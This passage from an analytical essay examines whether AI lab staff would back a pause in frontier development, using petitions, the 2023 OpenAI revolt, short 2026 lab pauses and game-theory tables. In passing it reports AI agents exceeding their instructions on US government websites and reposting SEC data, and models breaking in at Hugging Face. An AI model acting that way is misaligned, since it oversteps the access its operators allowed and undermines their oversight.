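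The stronger demand in 2025 probably explains some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. The Future of Life Institute may never have canvassed staff inside the labs, as the later organisers evidently did, and the Mythos disclosure and the Hugging Face break-in had not yet happened. An employee who signed in 2025 was asking for an end to their employer's main project, with no sign that anyone senior agreed. Signing then was closer to backing a costly pause than signing in 2026 was, and very few employees did it.

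The number of signatures isn't an upper limit on support for a pause either, because some people who would back one didn't sign. They might have agreed with Soares that the text was too weak, distrusted any plan that gives the US government more power over AI, or worried about a manager's reaction despite the anonymous option. Others were on holiday or ignore petitions. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI described his signature as conflicted because he is wary of how any government might use the technology, and someone with slightly stronger doubts would not have signed.

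About nine in ten of Anthropic's staff did not sign, so the share of staff who support a pause depends mostly on them. Suppose half of the 533 signatories would back a six-month halt. If 5% of the other 4,170 or so employees would too, support across the company is about 10%. If 30% of them would, it is about 32%. Assuming that all the signatories would back a halt, instead of half, adds less than six percentage points to either figure.

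What signatories do at work might be better evidence than the list. In August, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit parent, urged OpenAI to assign many more researchers to keeping self-improving AI aligned and under control. Mowshowitz reports that, as far as Shavit knew, about 20 people out of more than 1,000 were working on it. Days earlier, 330 OpenAI employees had signed a statement about the same danger. Researchers can't just reassign themselves, and Shavit blamed the leadership's priorities, but he also thought nothing would change unless enough researchers pushed for it "with their voices and feet."

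## Would staff back a pause that costs their own company?

Employees gave up almost nothing by signing Pacing the Frontier. Lab staff have occasionally had to take sides when jobs, money or their employer's future were at stake, and their choices then are better evidence of what they would accept. But nobody has yet asked them to accept a pause that would seriously damage their company.

### The revolt of November 2023

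On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Soon more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed.

Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered Altman a job running a new research group, and the signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs there too. They also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the sale probably wouldn't have happened if the company had collapsed.

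The signatories complained about how the board had handled the dismissal and said it wasn't competent to oversee the company. The revolt wasn't a vote on safety, because the directors hadn't proposed to slow anything down and didn't give a safety problem as their reason at the time. Someone who wanted slower progress could easily have signed, since the likely alternative was that the same people would do the same research at Microsoft, without a non-profit board above them. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the Superalignment team and had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter.

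One of the signatories' complaints was that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." Staff would have to accept something like this principle to support a pause that would ruin the company, and nearly all of them rejected it. But the board had given them no evidence of danger, and people might accept a sacrifice if they can see the reason for it.

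The staff overturned the decision in four days without anyone having to resign. If they had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no employees. A board that stopped training against the wishes of its staff could end up in the same position.

Employees would find it harder to defeat a pause ordered by their chief executive. In 2023 the staff had a popular leader to follow and a single employer offering to hire them all. Employees who objected to their chief executive's pause would have to find another leader or look for new jobs separately. The 2023 revolt is therefore mainly a warning to boards that want to pause over the chief executive's objections.

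### Refusing the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic gave up business over a principle unrelated to the speed of AI development. According to an analysis from Fudan University, it had introduced a version of Claude for national security customers in June 2025 and won a Defense Department contract the following month. Claude became the first frontier model that the US government authorised for its classified networks. Anthropic kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

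The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without those restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with both the Pentagon and defence contractors. Several Anthropic researchers publicly praised the refusal, and staff did not visibly revolt. Nobody has published figures on what the rest of the staff thought.

More surprisingly, several hundred employees of Google and a smaller group from OpenAI, both rivals of Anthropic, signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind later supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a court filing.

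OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately despite the letter, and Caitlin Kalinowski was the best-known employee to resign over the agreement. More than nine in ten OpenAI employees had forced out most of the board in 2023, but the employees who asked the leadership to turn down a contract in 2026 were a small minority, and they failed.

These employees wanted their companies to give something up, but the stakes were limited. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 1% of its revenue over the year to September 2026, although the designation put other business at risk. Refusing the Pentagon also didn't require anyone at Anthropic to stop building models. An employee could be proud of the refusal and still want the next model sooner, so that a company with these scruples would have more bargaining power.

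### Three pauses that cost little

The labs have also paused some of their own work. These are the closest real cases to a pause that costs the company, but all of them were short.

| Announced | What the company stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| August 18, 2026 (OpenAI) | Some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results | Two weeks |
| September 2026 (OpenAI) | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 |
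| November 30, 2026 (Anthropic) | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two concerns, the company's models' break-in at Hugging Face and the possibility that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. According to Axios, Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' capabilities were getting ahead of safety. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, reports a two-week pause.

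OpenAI had released Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after the announcement. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand had by then outstripped OpenAI's computing power, so the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The pause may have driven some customers elsewhere, but OpenAI clearly hadn't lost its market.

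OpenAI's September training halt followed more trouble with AI agents. The company disclosed that agents searching US government websites went beyond their instructions, and in one case posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the halt came on September 25, hours after that disclosure. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the halt from September 20. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

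Anthropic's delay was longer, and no incident forced it. In mid-August the company said a pause was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. By September its chief executive had changed his position, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that the companies had to improve their models more slowly.

In the autumn, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. That is about 3%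 of its technical staff, but a larger share of the teams they came from. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, presumably because Anthropic's other research continued and other companies kept going. Both could be right, since a delay can shrink a company's lead without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous system.

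Investors didn't seem to mind either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. The announcement came eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it couldn't have hurt the offering. Staff who own shares can lose money when their company pauses, but this pause raised the value of their shares.

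### How staff took the pauses

No group of current employees is known to have petitioned against any of the three pauses or resigned in protest. This is weak evidence of how staff would react to a costly pause, because everyone kept their pay, customers could still buy the existing models, and an engineer who disagreed with a two-week pause only had to wait two weeks.

Former insiders' public criticism was mostly that the companies hadn't done enough. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI and co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were "a good first step" but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls. In a resignation essay that appeared soon after the September halt, David Robinson complained that OpenAI waits for failures before it acts.

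Helen Toner was more positive about the August pause. She was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, and she lost her seat after the staff revolt. She wrote that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that pacing shouldn't mean a fixed delay.

Staff opinion probably helped to put slowing down on the agenda. At an all-hands meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals. According to Siddiqui's summary of a Bloomberg report, this came after resignations and widely read warnings from former researchers. Around the same time, Anthropic mentioned its employees' signatures on Pacing the Frontier when it explained how it might go further. Executives at both companies evidently thought that some of their staff wanted a slowdown, though the slowdowns they discussed mostly included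 rivals.

Employees could also be useful as witnesses. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a model and was moving its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake delay would be so outrageous that somebody inside would expose it. This argument is reasonable, because dozens of Anthropic's employees can see what its computers are doing and outsiders can't.

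### What stopping alone would achieve

Amodei favors a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is very hard to meet, because an employee could think the current race has a one in five chance of ending in disaster and still believe that safe AI is possible.

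In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes two ways for a company to slow down by itself. It can "burn a lead," using up its advantage over rivals to spend more time on safety without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race, slowing down or stopping even though others will overtake it.

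Staff can more easily accept a pause that uses up their company's lead than dropping out of the race, but such a pause can last only as long as the lead. If American labs are a few months apart, Anthropic's six-week delay may have used up a good part of its lead. A company can drop out for as long as it likes, but the companies that stay in the race would still pose the danger, which is the main reason staff give for not dropping out.

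Carlsmith argues that the situation may be less hopeless than it sounds, because if both sides fear extinction enough, each may prefer to go slowly as long as the other does too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Axios, like many others, has instead described the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does.

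He gives an example with two countries. If yours builds superintelligence and the other doesn't, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the other country builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it might fall to 10%.

Comparing the choices requires a value for each outcome where humanity survives. Suppose a world led by your side is worth 1, a world led by your rival 0.5, something in between 0.75, and extinction 0, and that if both sides race, each is equally likely to get there first. Only the probabilities of extinction come from Carlsmith. The table shows the average value of the result to you.

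| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You race | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A company does better by going slowly if its rival goes slowly (0.675 versus 0.50) and by racing if its rival races (0.35 versus 0.20). An employee who accepts these numbers would back a conditional pause and oppose a unilateral one, even if neither fear nor greed distorted their judgement.

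The answer depends heavily on how bad staff think a future led by their rival would be. If that future is worth less than about 0.11 to them, racing is better even when the rival waits, and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Few people at Anthropic are likely to think a future led by OpenAI is nearly as bad as extinction, but some may think so of one led by an authoritarian government. The same employee could therefore support a pause that depended on OpenAI's cooperation and reject one that depended on China's.

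The numbers can also favour stopping alone. The calculation so far assumes that only the winner's system matters. Suppose instead that both systems get built, that either could destroy humanity, and that the two risks are independent. Humanity then survives only if both go well, which has a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4). Racing against a racing rival is then worth 0.15, less than the 0.20 from staying out. Carlsmith makes the general point that your own racing may add danger on top of your rival's.

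Much of the disagreement among worried staff is about whether their lab's model would replace a more dangerous one or add another dangerous model to the world. Staff who expect it to replace one should want to keep going, while those who expect it to add one should want to stop, whatever anyone else does. For years, rivals have released models of similar ability within months of one another, which suggests that each new model is mostly an addition. But that won't persuade people who expect the first superintelligence to prevent all later ones.

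Carlsmith also warns that the real situation can be worse than either game, because a government or company that doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless and won't want an agreement.

### Rivals, influence and the right to decide

Worried staff often raise competition with China. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that coordination between American labs was feasible and might even be straightforward, but that an arms race with China was a much larger threat. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

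On that estimate, the argument is strong against a unilateral pause of a year or more but weak against one of a few weeks. It is also weaker if the government can hold Chinese developers back by other means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei himself says the United States has such means, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, pointed out in the same set of comments that China had indicated it wanted to cooperate on safety.

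The argument about influence is more specific to Anthropic. Amodei believes that a successful and careful company can pull its competitors towards better behaviour, which he calls a "race to the top." According to him, many recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

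If this is right, a company that stopped would lose some of its influence along with its market position. But Amodei concedes in a footnote that the method still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could therefore race to the top from second place. He thinks Anthropic's version of good practice is still badly inadequate, so spreading it isn't worth speeding up the whole field by being in front. He also suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic.

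The argument about hiring could even favour a pause. If competitors copy whatever attracts good researchers, a pause that attracted good researchers would put pressure on competitors to pause too. Nobody knows whether a pause would attract good researchers. Many of the best engineers want to work on the next model and might avoid a company that wasn't training one.

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave a reason against a company pausing alone that doesn't depend on competition. He agreed with OpenAI's position that democratic processes, rather than individual labs, should determine the pace of progress. An employee who holds this view could reasonably feel that a private company shouldn't decide on its own to delay cures for diseases. But a company that continues is also deciding for everyone without an electorate's approval.

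Carlsmith wants governments to handle much of the problem. He is relatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though still pessimistic in absolute terms, and thinks it should be illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. Such a law could delay Anthropic's models for longer than six weeks. Anthropic's staff might still prefer it to a unilateral pause, because OpenAI would face the same delay.

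Carlsmith is much less sure about international agreements, which could concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian states an advantage. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines similarly wrote in July that many proposals for a pause leave people worse off by centralising control. Carlsmith still wants to make it possible to slow down, and to keep working on alignment in the meantime.

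### Reasons to stop anyway

Carlsmith lists several reasons for dropping out of the race even when others will continue. The risks of pressing on may be too high. A company may want to ease the pressure on everyone else a little, or to do what it hopes anyone in its position would do, even if it doesn't expect them to. Or its people may decide that they must not be the ones who destroy humanity, even if somebody else is going to do it.

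RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post, puts numbers on the standard reply. If things have an 80% chance of going right when your company gets there first, and only 60% when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet because it doubles the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. This assumes that the company's withdrawal gives the lead to someone less careful and has no other effect.

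The 80% figure is the weak point. Staff at two labs can each believe that their own company is the more careful one, but at most one group can be right. Employees are also badly placed to judge, since they often joined their company because they trusted it more than the others. RogerDearnaley attributes Anthropic's caution about stopping partly to Amodei's low opinion of his former boss, Altman. Someone at OpenAI might well reverse the two numbers.

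A company that drops out also doesn't have to close. Carlsmith points out that it could put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results, which would help the labs that kept going. Amodei's argument that safety researchers need the most powerful models counts against this plan.

Calculations about outcomes won't persuade an employee who refuses to take part in something that might kill everyone, because they object to their own involvement. Such employees are more likely to resign, as Jacob Coxon did, than to stay and vote for a pause.

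### A pledge to stop if enough others do

Some staff may favour stopping but see no point in doing so alone. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote in July that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs can see that the others also want to slow down. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from May 2026, describes a plan for making that visible.

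Under one proposal, each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier lab made the same promise, with both numbers still to be set. The labs would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A researcher could keep the promise by taking holiday or unpaid leave, by walking out, or by coming to work and working only on safety.

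The organisers would start with a survey to find out whether any version of the pledge was acceptable and what would keep people from signing. They would then build a website that checked each person's employer and kept the names secret until the condition was met. Until then, it would publish totals for each lab without identifying the lab. The plan follows the moratorium on mirror life, in which biologists agreed not to create organisms built from mirror-image molecules because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

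The plan rests on a guess, which could well be true, that some researchers keep working on technology they fear because they feel powerless to change its course alone. Suppose 400 people at a lab would each stop if they knew that 300 colleagues would stop with them, but none would stop alone. An outsider would see no support for a pause, but the pledge would reveal 400 supporters. If each of them needed 500 colleagues to join, though, they would never act.

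Staff support for a pause may also be lacking. Researchers might carry on because they think the work is worth the risk, or because they believe their own part is harmless. A low total on the website couldn't show whether people didn't want a pause or were afraid to sign, although the survey might. A low total could also do harm, since a worried researcher who saw that only 27 colleagues had signed would feel more alone.

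A high total would be ambiguous too, because someone who expects the condition to fail can sign without risking anything and still feel brave. The condition requires *N* signatures at every lab, so the pledge takes effect only if the least willing lab reaches *N*. If *N* were 100, Meta's 62 launch-day signatories to the much milder Pacing the Frontier statement would have fallen short, and the 18 people from all the smaller employers on that list couldn't have covered xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The totals would mean more if the condition covered only two or three American labs, but then more rivals would keep running during the pause.

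Pledgers would also take risks that the OpenAI staff of 2023 mostly avoided. Microsoft had promised those employees jobs, while pledgers would have no such promise and might lose their income for months. Their names would become public when their managers had the most reason to be angry. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, and those on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. Researchers in China might also face government scrutiny. The proposer admits there is probably no risk-free way even to confirm a work email address.

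One commenter doubted that a walkout would slow progress if progress depended more on computers and data than on researchers. He also estimated that the labs he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people at xAI to join. The proposer replied that the labs still needed their researchers, but agreed that it might soon be too late for a walkout to make much difference.
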